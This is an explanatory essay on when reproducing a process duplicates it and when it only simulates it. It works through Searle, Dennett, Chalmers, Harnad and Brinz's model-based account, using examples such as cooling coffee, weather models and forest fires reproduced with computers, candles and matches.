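# When reproducing a process duplicates it and when it only simulates it

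## What simulating and duplicating a process mean, and three tests for telling them apart

A weather model describes rain by calculating how much will fall on a town, but it produces no rain. A total artificial heart, which surgeons implant in place of a patient's own heart, does some of the natural heart's work by pumping blood. Philosophers call a reproduction like the weather model a simulation. They call a reproduction a duplicate if it is a second instance of the original process.

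Simulated rain is easy to tell from real rain without a theory. Devices like the analog silicon neuron are harder to classify. This is a transistor circuit whose voltages and currents follow equations like those of a nerve cell. Its voltages are physically real rather than calculated, but it has no cell membrane, and no charged atoms flow in and out of it as they do in a living neuron. Whether it is a neuron in another material or only a very good simulation of one depends on what makes something a duplicate.

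### The terms, with a cup of coffee

Take a cup of coffee going cold on a kitchen table. The cooling is the target, meaning the original process that something else is going to reproduce. The coffee's temperature is a physical quantity, a feature that somebody can measure. The governing equation is the rule by which such quantities change. For the coffee it is, roughly, Newton's law of cooling:

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

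Here T is the temperature of the coffee, R is the temperature of the room, and k is a number larger for a thin cup than for an insulated mug. The further the coffee is above room temperature, the faster it cools. If the coffee starts at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, and k is 0.05 per minute, it is at about 56 °C after ten minutes.

Johannes Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, follows the philosophy of science in treating a model as mathematics together with an interpretation that ties it to the world. The equation above isn't about anything until we say that T stands for the temperature of some coffee. Brinz points out that physicists can also use Kepler's equations for the planets to describe the electron in a hydrogen atom. This gives a different model because the interpretation changes, even though the mathematics stays the same.

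Last, a causal power is an ability to bring something about. Hot coffee can warm a pair of hands or scald a tongue.

If someone types the equation into a spreadsheet, the laptop starts from 80, subtracts the loss for each second in turn, and reaches about 56 after six hundred steps. This is a numerical simulation, in which a digital computer calculates, step by step, numbers that stand for the target's quantities. The laptop's processor may well be at 56 °C too, but its temperature would have nothing to do with the coffee's.

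In general, a simulation is any process whose states we can map onto the states of a model of the target. By this definition, every duplicate is also a simulation, since a second cup of coffee maps onto the model of the first. Brinz follows the usual convention of using "simulation" only for simulations that are not duplicates.

### Searle's distinction

John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher of mind and language, made the distinction prominent. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His main argument was a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand out in reply to the ones that come in. By following the rules, he produces answers that pass for a native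 speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the conversation.

Near the end of the paper, Searle generalizes this point. He writes that a simulation needs only "the right input and output and a program in the middle", so a computer can simulate pain and love as easily as fires and rainstorms. A duplicate needs the target's causal powers. Searle was concerned with intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something, and he argues that any mechanism that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

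Searle calls this last claim trivial, and it is if "equal" means only "able to produce the same result". If brains produce intentionality, anything else that produces it must be able to do at least that much. But the claim needs an argument if "equal" also means that the mechanism must match the brain in other ways, such as its voltages or chemistry.

Searle argues that a program can't supply the powers because it is a set of purely formal rules, which can be run on almost anything. He mentions a computer described by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, built from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and imagines another made of water pipes and valves. Only the pipes could flood a cellar, whichever program the two computers were running. The program itself provides only the power to get from one step to the next, so running it doesn't guarantee any further effect.

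On this conclusion, a machine running a program could still have the power in question, but it would need to have it for some reason other than running the program. Searle accepted this. He wrote that brains also carry out any number of programs under some description, and brains think. In an interview with Almond (2009), he allowed that a machine might be computing and also thinking, so long as the computing was not what made it think. So we can't disqualify a silicon neuron merely because somebody can describe it with equations or a program, since we can describe a real neuron that way too.

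### What Searle left open about materials

Many critics have accused Searle of chauvinism about materials, a complaint that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* discusses at some length. The complaint has some merit, but Searle's 1980 paper is more open to other materials than the charge suggests. He grants that Martians might have minds even though their brains are made of different stuff. He says it is an empirical question whether other physical and chemical processes could do what neurons do, just as it is whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. In a later paper, *Minds and Brains Without Programs*, quoted in Murphy (2018), *searle on artificial intelligence ai*, he lists silicon chips, vacuum tubes, transistors and even beer cans as candidates, and says that philosophy alone can't settle whether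 any of them would work.

In the same 1980 paper, he dismisses stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes as the wrong kind of stuff, and guesses that intentionality depends as much as lactation does on the particular biochemistry that produces it. If the question is empirical, it's hard to see how he could rule out water pipes in advance. The beer cans in the later list suggest that he may have relaxed this view. When Almond interviewed him, he said that nothing in principle prevents a man-made thinking machine. His reason was that human beings are already thinking machines, which shows that a machine can think but leaves open whether one without any biology can.

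The photosynthesis comparison is also hard to apply to neurons. If a chemist built a light-driven device without chlorophyll, the test would be roughly whether it uses light to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar. It is much less obvious which of a neuron's effects corresponds to the sugar. It might be the voltage spike, the chemicals that the cell releases onto its neighbours, or its contribution to somebody's understanding of Chinese. We can test by experiment whether transistors have a given power, but first someone has to say which power matters. Brinz complains that Searle never explains how to interpret or apply "the same causal powers", and that no well-developed account of duplication exists, although philosophers have written a great deal about simulation.

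### The three tests

Here are three proposals for filling that gap. Each is a condition that a candidate system must meet to duplicate a target.

The most permissive test is the **same-equations test**, by which a system duplicates a target if both obey the same governing equations. The equations count as the same if one can be turned into the other by renaming the variables and changing the units. For example, when a tank of water drains through a long thin tube, the level drops faster the higher the water stands above the outlet, by the same rule that governs the coffee. Replacing "degrees above room temperature" in the coffee equation with "height above the outlet" gives the equation for the tank, so by this test the tank duplicates the cooling.

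For this test, a candidate "obeys" the equation only if its own physical quantities follow it. The water level in the tank does this as it falls. The laptop's memory cells switch between high and low voltage, and only the numbers we read off them follow the equation. If "obey" covered those numbers too, every accurate calculation would count as a duplicate, and the distinction would be lost.

The **same-quantities test** keeps that condition and also requires the variables in the equations to be the same physical quantities in both systems, such as temperature in both or voltage in both. The tank fails this test because a water level is not a temperature, but a cup of tea passes. The test requires the same kinds of quantities but doesn't specify how close their values must be.

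This test still doesn't check what causes the changes. A controller could measure the room temperature, calculate how warm a cup of coffee would be by now, and adjust a hotplate to keep a pan of water at that temperature. The pan's temperature would be real and would follow the right equation. But the coffee cools at that rate because of how fast heat escapes from it, while the pan does so because the controller adjusts the hotplate to match the calculation.

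The **same-powers test** comes closest to Searle's own wording. It requires that a duplicate be able to bring about the same effects as the target. As it stands this runs together two things that can come apart, so it's best to split it:

- *Outward powers* are what a system can do to the things around it. The controlled pan can warm your hands just as the coffee can.
- The *inner process* is the causal process inside a system by which it does what it does. In the coffee this is the loss of heat to a cooler room, and in the pan it includes a thermometer, a calculation and a heating element.

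An electric car and a petrol car can both carry passengers to work, but one uses magnets and the other burns fuel, so they have the same outward power and different inner processes. Conversely, a petrol engine on a test stand burns fuel just as it would in a car, but carries no passengers. Anyone who says that a device has "the same causal powers" as its target therefore has to say whether they mean the outward power, the inner process, or both.

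Searle emphasizes what happens inside the system. He refers to the "internal" causal powers of brains, and in the interview with Almond he insists that a machine could behave exactly like a person and have no mental life at all. But understanding, if brains produce it, is itself an effect inside the system, and nobody can check for it from outside the way one checks whether blood is moving. The inner process then becomes the main evidence for the effect. Searle reasons this way about animals when he says that we credit apes and dogs with minds partly because they behave sensibly and partly because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

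### Why a duplicate is not an exact copy

Brinz concludes that a duplicate has to share the causal powers of its target that are *relevant* to the phenomenon under discussion. Requiring it to share every causal power would be too strict. Tea would fail to duplicate coffee by that standard, because it smells different, has less caffeine and leaves a different stain, but so would a second cup of coffee from the same pot. Brinz makes the same point with a brain. To duplicate *all* the causal powers of a Chinese speaker's brain, you would need to copy the speaker's memories and emotions too, and nobody needs those particular memories to understand Chinese. A natural kind is a class, such as gold or electrons, whose members are alike in ways that support reliable inference from one to another. Brinz says that requiring a duplicate to belong to the same natural kind as its target is also too demanding,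 partly because it would exclude artificial hearts.

Without some limit on which respects count as "relevant", anything could qualify as a duplicate. If only weight matters, a bag of flour duplicates a brain of the same weight. Brinz proposes that a scientific model of the target determine which respects matter, which at least takes the choice away from people promoting the device. Even if one rejects that proposal, the respects must be settled before anyone looks at the candidate, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the ones on which it does well.

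Once we have settled the respects in which we are comparing two systems, we also have to choose a grain, which is how finely we describe their quantities or powers. Say the tea has a k of 0.048 where the coffee has 0.05, and both start at 80 °C. After ten minutes the tea is at 57.1 °C and the coffee at 56.4 °C, and they are never more than a degree apart. The tea duplicates the cooling of the coffee if a degree is close enough, but not if we require a tenth of a degree. Brinz borrows a standard remedy from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, which is to state an accepted margin of error along with the model.

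Grain also covers how much detail we compare. We could describe the coffee by one temperature, by the temperature at every point in the cup, or by the motion of each molecule. Powers can also be described in more or less detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking. They walk if walking is getting about upright by putting one leg in front of the other, but not if the description includes the calf muscles.

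Nearly everything passes if the grain is coarse enough, but fewer things pass as it gets finer, until only the target itself does. We can at least rule out the finest grains. No two neurons are identical, even of the same type in the same brain, so a standard that one healthy neuron fails when compared with its neighbour is too strict for a silicon neuron.

### What a good test has to do

A good test has to sort the clear cases correctly, so one that counts a computed rainstorm as rain is wrong. It also has to provide a reason for classifying the analog silicon neuron one way or the other. That reason should already have helped sort the clear cases, because anybody can write a rule that simply includes or excludes transistors.

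The silicon neuron is a hard case because the tests concern different facts about it. The same-equations test depends on how closely the circuit's behaviour follows the equations for a nerve cell. The same-quantities test depends on whether a voltage across a transistor is the same quantity as a voltage across a cell membrane. To compare outward powers, we would have to know what the circuit can do to living cells around it. To compare inner processes, we would have to know whether a current of electrons through silicon can count as the same process as a flow of ions through a membrane.

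## The simulated storm

### What a weather model does

A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, imaginary boxes of air perhaps ten kilometres across. For each cell, the computer stores numbers for pressure, temperature, moisture and wind. It uses equations for the movement of air and heat to work out what those numbers will be a short time later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches tomorrow or next week. Scaruffi, in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, traces the approach to Lewis Richardson's 1922 study, published decades before electronic computers existed.

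Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, the cells are 10 kilometres wide, and the program moves forward 100 seconds at a time. In 100 seconds the wind carries air one kilometre, or a tenth of a cell. A very simple rule for moisture would be:

new moisture = old moisture + 0.1 × (moisture of the cell to the west − old moisture)

If a cell holds 8 grams of water vapour per kilogram of air and its western neighbour holds 12, the new value is 8.4. If air at that temperature can only hold 8.3, the program moves some of the excess from the number for vapour to the number for liquid water. It also raises the temperature slightly, because condensing water gives off heat. When enough liquid has built up, it rains in the model. Real models use much more elaborate rules but update their cells in the same general way.

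The computed storm fails the same-equations test because, as with the laptop and the coffee, only the numbers we read off the memory follow the equations. It fails the same-quantities test because the memory holds voltages and no moisture, and it fails the same-powers test because nothing in the chip condenses and nothing in the room gets wet. A test that counted it as a duplicate of a storm would be a bad test, but it fails all three, so we can't use it to choose between them.

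### The argument from rain and fire

Searle used the storm against strong AI. Nobody thinks that a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn down the neighbourhood, he writes, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched, so why would anyone think that a simulation of understanding understands? Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A computer simulation of a rainstorm wets nothing, and a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing.
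2. A computer simulation of understanding stands to understanding as those simulations stand to rain and fire.
3. So a computer simulation of understanding understands nothing.

Everyone in this debate accepts that simulated rain wets nothing and simulated fire burns nothing. They disagree about whether understanding is like rain and fire in this respect. Searle argues that it is, because a computer has only inputs, outputs and a program to work with. That is a fair description of the computer, but whether it can duplicate a process also depends on what the process requires. Rain requires water. If some other process requires only that certain steps lead from certain inputs to certain outputs, then a computer has everything it needs to duplicate that process.

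Searle anticipates the reply that brains process information and rainstorms don't, so a computer can do what a brain does even though it can't do what a storm does. He answers that "information processing" is ambiguous. If it means what people do when they think about a sum, with some grasp of what the numbers mean, computers don't do it. If it only means taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, computers do it, but so do stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes, and it no longer connects the brain with the computer in any special way.

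This is a good answer to anyone whose whole argument rests on the phrase "information processing", but it doesn't show that understanding, like rain, can be simulated without being produced. Searle relies on the Chinese room for that, and the storm example gives readers unconvinced by the Chinese room no further reason to agree.

### Describing a hurricane and doing something

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher much friendlier to AI than Searle, discussed a simulated hurricane in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), two years before Searle's paper. He thought it just as silly as Searle did to expect the simulation to get anyone wet, and compared that expectation to cowering before the word "lion".

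On his account, a hurricane program takes in descriptions of weather conditions and gives back descriptions of what a hurricane would do next. The vortex moving up a map on the screen is only a convenient way to display those descriptions. The program is in effect a vast collection of if-then statements that programmers derive from a theory of hurricanes. Writing it forces them to find gaps in the theory, and running it lets them check thousands of storm histories for anything implausible.

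Dennett then imagines a similar program for pain. Someone types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto a person's left foot, and the computer prints that the person is hopping about and screaming. A sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour, so the programmers add descriptions of nerve activity and memory. The sceptic says the pain itself is missing, so they add a line reporting a pain, and then several more on how it throbs and stabs. The sceptic still objects that nothing painful is going on in the computer. Dennett agrees, but replies that the program was only meant to describe pain, just as the hurricane program describes a storm without creating low pressure inside the computer.

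But computers can do things as well as describe them. Dennett's example is Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed blocks around when given typed commands. He suggests using the pain program to control a robot. The robot would tremble, duck falling objects and report where it hurt. It then becomes clear that the sceptic wanted real pain all along, made artificially, as Friedrich Wöhler made real urea in 1828.

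Whether that is possible depends on what sort of thing pain is. Dennett points out that an artificial flower isn't a flower, but artificial colouring really does colour things. Similarly, a wine made elsewhere wouldn't be Château Latour even if no chemist or connoisseur could tell the difference, whereas anybody can make real vodka almost anywhere. He thinks intelligence is like colouring, because both are defined by what they do. He is less sure about pain, which we associate with soft flesh and the struggle to survive.

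We can't tell from the hurricane example which of these comparisons is right for the mind. But it gives us a reason not to infer from a program that describes pain that no machine could feel pain.

### Processes that survive being simulated

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) offers a general rule for sorting these cases. He starts with a system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the connections between them work. A property is an *organizational invariant* if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, and replacing small parts with others that do the same local job.

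Chalmers argues that a well-designed simulation has the same causal topology as its target. One stored number really affects the next, so the computer isn't just a list of statements about the storm. In the moisture example, if the western cell had held 16 instead of 12, the new value would have been 8.8 instead of 8.4. At the level of cells, then, the computer contains a real pattern of cause and effect that matches the storm's. Chalmers concludes that the simulation *replicates* any property that depends only on that pattern and merely simulates the rest.

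Wetness is in the second group. If electronic counters replaced every drop of water in a storm, and each counter signalled to its neighbours whenever its drop would have affected them, the pattern of interactions would be intact, but nothing would get wet because there would be no water. Chalmers similarly says that being a hurricane requires wind and air.

Simulating temperature doesn't duplicate it either, which is less obvious because temperature isn't tied to any one material. Coffee, iron and air can all be at 20 °C. But if we replaced their moving molecules with counters that represented the molecules' speeds, we would keep the pattern and lose the heat, because temperature requires the right physical quantity, whatever the material. Likewise, a cell membrane and a transistor can both have a voltage, but a number that represents a voltage doesn't supply one.

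Adding does survive a change of hardware. If you replace a mechanical adding machine's gears with transistors that carry digits in the same pattern, it still gives 12 for 7 and 5. In the June 2026 blog post *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert borrows an example from a colleague, Shamil Chandaria, who imagines a computer simulating the hardware of a pocket calculator. You could do your accounts on the simulated calculator even though it isn't made of plastic and wires.

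Searle agrees that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", but he denies that a machine has any idea that its "4" means four. He would presumably say that it doesn't add if adding includes knowing what the numerals mean. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), an imaginary discussion between three students, one student makes fun of this demanding notion of calculation. If a machine must feel like a schoolchild doing sums before it can calculate, then we will need a far more complicated program, one that gets careless and doodles in the margin. The joke works because we normally count a calculation as genuine if it reliably gets the right answer, regardless of how it felt.

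Simulated chess is still chess for a slightly different reason. The rules fix which moves are legal and what counts as winning, but they don't require wooden pieces, and people have long played by post. If a program that simulates a chess player prints "knight to f3" and its opponent accepts the move, the knight is on f3. Dennett's contrast between describing and doing doesn't hold here, since describing a move to your opponent is a way of making it. In a similar example from Conscious Entities (2014), a blog on the philosophy of mind, a simulated flight to Paris leaves you where you were, but the route the program works out is the actual route.

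These cases are awkward for the same-quantities test because gear positions and voltages are different physical quantities, yet both machines add. One could reply that the variables in addition are numbers, which aren't physical quantities, so the test has nothing to compare. That would make the test useless for adding rather than wrong about it. The test works well for rain but may not suit a calculator, and before applying it to a neuron we would need to know whether what a neuron does is more like warming or more like adding.

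Chalmers can answer Searle's point that stomachs and hurricanes process information too. Digestion carries out some computation, he says, but that isn't what makes it digestion, since a computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything. He thinks minds are different because most mental properties are organizational invariants, and he defends this with a thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. If he is right, a simulated mind is a mind. He agrees with Searle that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, so an argument against him has to rest on facts about minds.

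### Heat and thought

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argues that Chalmers conflates two kinds of causal structure. His example is a simulated furnace, which heats only a simulated house, however detailed the simulation is. The simulation mirrors the furnace *formally*, meaning that we can interpret its symbols as standing for the furnace's parts and states, but it lacks the furnace's physical causes. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² describes a circle but isn't round.

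Harnad accepts that a computer has a causal structure. A machine simulating the solar system is a physical object, subject to physical laws just as the planets are. But it has the wrong structure for a solar system, because it contains circuits executing an algorithm rather than bodies orbiting or attracting one another.

Chalmers can accept all of this about furnaces and planets, since heating and orbiting aren't organizational invariants. He and Harnad disagree about thinking. Harnad explains the disagreement by saying that only the thinker can observe thought. If someone claimed that a computed furnace was warming the house, we could check by touching the radiator. But if feeling is a physical process like heating, a computed brain might lack it entirely, and nobody could tell from the outside.

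This explains why a mistake here would be hard to catch, but it doesn't show that Chalmers has made one. Thinking could be hard to observe and still be like adding. Harnad states flatly in his abstract that computers can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. His argument supports only the weaker claim that feeling *may* depend on physical dynamics and that Chalmers hasn't ruled this out.

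Harnad's "dynamism" is the view that some physical dynamics may be essential to a mind, though not necessarily biological ones. He distinguishes it from what he calls neuralism, the view that the brain's own chemistry is essential. An analog silicon neuron has physical dynamics, so his objection to computed minds doesn't automatically apply to it. He leaves open which dynamics would be the right ones.

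### Can simulated rain wet simulated people?

Another, stranger reply to the storm argument is that the simulated rain may wet someone. In Hofstadter's dialogue, a physics student called Chris points out that a simulated hurricane's 200-mile-an-hour winds don't tear up the computer's memory. Sandy, a philosophy student, answers that Chris is looking from the wrong place. A detailed enough program could include people on the ground, and to them the storm would be real and wet. To see it from outside, we would need "computational glasses", a way of decoding what is in the memory.

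Chris objects that with the right glasses you could call anything a hurricane. I think most readers will agree, and Sandy partly does too, conceding that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane. But Sandy also points out that the concept is broader than we might expect, asking whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot is a hurricane and whether there could be a microscopic one on a neutron star. These examples weaken the concept's tie to the Earth's air and sea, but they still involve rotating matter.

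The simulated people help Sandy's case only if they can feel the rain, and whether simulated people can feel anything is the question in dispute. Reichert makes this point in a footnote and adds that the answer may also depend on whether "wetness" means an experience or a physical property of water.

Sandy's suggestion does show that a thing's outward powers depend on what is around it, and this point doesn't rely on anyone's experience. Computed rain changes the numbers for computed coats, just as Harnad's computed furnace changes the numbers for a computed house, but neither wets a coat or warms a house outside the program. So when someone claims that a device has the same outward powers as its target, we should ask what those powers affect. A silicon neuron might excite other silicon neurons but have no effect on a living one.

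Chalmers's later work on virtual reality gives Sandy some support. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, rejecting the more common view that they are fictions, like characters in a novel. In *Virtual Realism*, Beisbart (2019) responds that if this argument is sound, it should also apply to scientific simulations, so a simulated galaxy would be a real object too. The same would presumably be true of the storm in a weather model.

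But something can be real without being a duplicate. A simulated galaxy might be a real data structure and still contain no stars. Chalmers thinks some virtual things do fully belong to the ordinary kind, such as a virtual calculator, because it calculates. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual worlds always implement their originals selectively. Even a detailed virtual car leaves out the fuel, the pistons or at least the molecules, and Juul would rather describe overlaps between the virtual and the real than classify an object as one or the other.

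Juul is right that something is always missing, but the missing part matters only if it belongs to the respect in which we are comparing the two things. A virtual calculator has no battery compartment, but neither does a solar-powered one, and both can calculate. A virtual car's lack of fuel and pistons does matter if we are comparing it with a real car as transport, because it can't take anybody to the shops. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers answers both critics by saying more about what digital objects and data structures are, and he still holds that virtual objects are digital ones. So even on his generous account of what exists inside a computer, the storm in a weather model is a real *digital* event that drops no rain on anyone outside.

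### The storm in arguments about AI consciousness

People still use the storm to argue that AI systems can't be conscious. Reichert says he often encounters the argument in public discussion, where people treat it as a decisive objection. A comment on the social network Bluesky prompted his post. He also finds the argument in a recent paper by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He reads Seth as making only the modest point that a simulation doesn't automatically inherit the properties of what it simulates, which he doesn't dispute.

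He criticizes the stronger use, in which he finds two arguments. The first is that a simulation of consciousness isn't consciousness. If "simulation" means a fake, this is true by definition, and we learn nothing about computers from it. The second is that a simulated brain isn't a brain and therefore isn't conscious. But a simulated calculator isn't made of plastic and still calculates, so the conclusion follows only if consciousness requires something that the simulation leaves out.

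Some opponents of machine consciousness provide the missing premise. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, argue that only a living body that maintains itself can be a subject of experience, and that an AI is at best a "functional mimic". This is a claim about consciousness that could be true or false, and their argument doesn't need the comparison with a storm.

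Reichert's criticism seems correct to me, but rain is still a counterexample to the claim that a simulation must be the real thing if it is accurate in every detail, just as adding is a counterexample to the claim that a simulation can never be the real thing. We can't use either example to classify a process that we haven't yet examined.

The storm argument also applies less directly to an analog silicon neuron than to a computed one, because the analog neuron has real voltages, while a weather model produces no real rain. The analog neuron might still not be a duplicate, but anyone who claims this would have to show that its voltages are the wrong ones or come about in the wrong way.

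## A forest fire reproduced by a computer, by candles and by matches

A critic can deny that a device is a duplicate because it has the wrong physical quantities, or because its quantities change for the wrong reasons. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz turns each objection into a condition that a duplicate must meet. The main example is a forest fire reproduced on a laptop, with candles, or with matches.

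### Which causal powers count

Brinz rejects two readings of Searle's "same causal powers" as too demanding. One requires a duplicate to have every power of its target, and the other requires it to belong to the same natural kind. The second would also require deciding where one kind ends and another begins, which is notoriously difficult. On the remaining reading, a duplicate needs only the powers relevant to the phenomenon under discussion.

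Searle probably meant something like this too. In his BBC radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), he compared the brain to a petrol engine that drives a car at 75 miles per hour. A diesel engine that does the same must have at least the same power output, but it doesn't need spark plugs. He added that if Martians had minds and only green slime in their heads, the slime would have causal powers equal to a brain's.

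In these examples, Searle requires only the same result. Brinz's account also requires that the result come about by the same relevant process. If the model we are using describes ions crossing membranes, the Martians' slime could have all the powers Searle requires and still not duplicate a brain on Brinz's account.

### A model and its two interpretations

Brinz uses scientists' models to decide which powers are relevant, because scientists who build a model already have to separate the causes that matter to a phenomenon from the details that don't. Brinz divides a model's interpretation into two parts. The *interpretation of the variables and parameters* (IVP) specifies the measurable property that each variable or parameter stands for. The *interpretation of the transition rules* (ITR) specifies the causal processes that change those properties.

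For the cup of coffee, the IVP is that T is a temperature, and the ITR is that T falls because heat escapes into the room. The pan on the controlled hotplate satisfied the IVP but not the ITR.

Two models can differ only in the causes they include, as in Brinz's example of a planet's orbit. To a first approximation, the classical model and Einstein's have the same equations for the same positions. But in the classical model the orbit is caused by a gravitational force, while in Einstein's it is caused by the bending of space, through which the planet moves with no force acting on it.

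The forest-fire model divides the ground into square cells. Each cell holds a 0 for empty ground, a 1 for an unburned tree or a 2 for a burning tree. At every step, all the cells follow these rules at once:

1. A tree with no burning neighbour stays as it is.
2. A tree with a burning neighbour catches fire.
3. A burning tree becomes empty ground.
4. Empty ground stays empty.

Suppose that only the cells directly above, below, left and right count as neighbours. A fire in a very small wood might then go like this:

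```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3
1 1 0 1    1 2 0 1    2 0 0 1    0 0 0 1
0 2 1 0    0 0 2 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0
1 0 1 1    1 0 1 1    1 0 2 1    1 0 0 2
```

In the first step, the trees above and to the right of the fire ignite, and the original tree burns out. The fire then moves into the top left corner and down towards the bottom right, where it goes out at step 4. The trees in the other two corners survive because they only touch burning cells diagonally.

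According to the IVP, these numbers stand for empty ground, healthy trees and burning trees. According to the ITR, trees catch fire because heat from burning neighbours reaches them. With a different interpretation, the same grid could describe an infectious disease, with 2 for someone who is ill and 0 for someone who can no longer catch it.

### Brinz's definitions

Brinz defines simulation and duplication relative to a model. A simulation only has to map onto the model's mathematical states, but a duplicate has to do more.

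A physical system D *duplicates* a target T, relative to a model M of T, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. D's measurable properties are isomorphic to M's mathematical states, which means that they correspond one to one and have the same structure.
2. These are the properties that the IVP specifies.
3. D changes through the causal processes that the ITR specifies.

The idea behind the conditions is that a duplicate is something else the model correctly describes. The scientist may have had a forest in mind, but if the model, including its interpretations, is also true of another thing, that thing duplicates the forest fire.

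### The laptop, the candles and the matches

Brinz imagines that the laptop represents each cell of the grid with two capacitors, components that store electric charge. If neither holds a charge, the pair stands for empty ground. A charge on only the second stands for a tree, and a charge on only the first stands for a burning tree. Brinz admits that real computer memory is more complicated. Whenever a cell in the model changes, its pair of capacitors changes too, so the laptop simulates the fire. But capacitors aren't trees and nothing sets them alight, so the laptop fails the second and third conditions.

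The laptop that calculated the coffee's temperature also failed the same-equations test, because no quantity in it fell as the equation describes. It is less clear that a computer reproducing the forest fire fails. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are only labels, since a burning tree isn't twice as much of anything as a healthy one, and each pair of capacitors does go through three states in the right order. When a process consists of a few distinct states, a digital computer may pass the same-equations test, and we need the IVP to exclude it.

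Someone who shares Chalmers's view of virtual objects might say that the laptop contains virtual trees that are virtually on fire. Brinz replies that virtual fire still isn't the property the IVP specifies. Brinz also borrows Claus Beisbart's argument that the calculation doesn't determine what the virtual objects are. The same calculation could simulate an epidemic, with sick patients instead of burning trees, whereas a real flame is a flame however anyone interprets it.

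Next, Brinz imagines students who stand candles on a large chessboard to represent trees. They light one in the middle and then follow the rules, lighting some candles and removing others at each step. The candles really burn, so they satisfy the IVP, but Brinz says they fail the ITR because the fire spreads through the students' intentional actions and not through the laws of thermodynamics. PhysioNet's *Growing a Scattered-Seed Forest* describes a similar, real classroom exercise on paper, in which students roll a die to place the trees and draw red circles around the ones that catch fire. The paper forest fails for the same reasons as the laptop.

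The laws of thermodynamics apply to the candles too, so this isn't quite right. Each wick catches fire because a flame heats it, and a student could even light every new candle from its burning neighbour. But the students' rules determine which candle catches fire next. If they decided that fire should jump two squares, it would. In a forest, the next tree burns only if enough heat reaches it. So the ITR has to specify why the rules hold, as well as what happens each time something ignites. The hotplate is similar, since ordinary heat warms the water but a controller determines how much.

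Finally, Brinz replaces the candles with matches, close enough together for each to ignite the next. The students light one. The matches burn, and heat carries the fire from one to another, so the board duplicates a forest fire relative to the model. It does so because the fire spreads by itself, not because matches are more like trees than candles are. The College of Wooster's *Fire fronts*, a page about research on spreading flames, describes a 1982 Moscow television documentary in which a flame passes from candle to candle by itself. Those candles would also satisfy the ITR.

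### How the conditions relate to the three tests

The first two conditions together amount to the same-quantities test, and the third adds a test of the inner process. Brinz points out that nothing can satisfy the ITR without satisfying the IVP, since heat can't spread a fire among parts that can't burn. The test of the inner process therefore already includes the same-quantities test. Stating them separately is still useful because it shows that the candles meet more of the conditions than the laptop does.

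Brinz doesn't separately require a duplicate to affect its surroundings as the original does. A board of matches can't burn down a village or fill a valley with smoke, but this doesn't count against it as a duplicate of a forest fire, because the model has no variables for villages or smoke. Anyone who cares about such effects would need a model that includes them.

### What the simplified rules leave out

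Brinz's rules simplify the published model they are based on. *Self-organized criticality in a forest-fire model* (Drossel and Schwabl, 1992) introduced a small probability of lightning, f, so that a tree can catch fire without a burning neighbour. *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality* (Clar, Drossel and Schwabl, 1996) gives a fuller set of rules, in which an empty cell grows a new tree with probability p and a tree next to a fire escapes with probability g. Setting f, p and g to zero gives Brinz's version.

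With growth and lightning, the forest keeps burning and recovering. In the long run, as many trees must grow as burn. If trees fill a share ρ of the cells, the average number that burn after each lightning strike is therefore about:

(p/f) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

Clar and colleagues report that on a large square grid with very rare lightning, trees occupy about 41% of the sites. If an empty site is 10,000 times as likely to grow a tree in a given step as a tree is to be struck by lightning, the average strike burns roughly 14,000 trees.

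A board of matches can't reproduce this cycle because burnt matches don't grow back. It duplicates a forest fire relative to Brinz's four rules, but not relative to the full 1992 model, although Brinz says it does. This error doesn't affect the definitions, and leaving out regrowth is reasonable for a single fire because a forest burns down far faster than it grows.

The candles in the Moscow documentary come a little closer to the full model, because their wicks soak up more oil and can burn again. But if the ITR includes new trees growing in the empty spaces, the candles don't satisfy it either, since soaking up oil isn't growing.

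### How exact the match must be

No two fires are exactly alike, so if we took "isomorphic" literally, no fire would duplicate another. Brinz therefore allows a margin of error. The board and the forest each only have to fit the model, not each other directly. If both have exactly the model's structure, they also have the same structure as each other.

When margins of error are allowed, two systems can both fit a model without being equally close to each other. Suppose the model predicts that half the trees will burn, and we accept an error of five percentage points. A forest that loses 45% of its trees and a board that loses 55% of its matches both fit the model, but they differ from each other by ten points. Brinz also says that the duplicate's measurements must be close enough to the *target's*, and the board would fail that test if the margin were still five points. Anyone who states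 a margin should therefore say whether it applies to the distance from the model or from the target.

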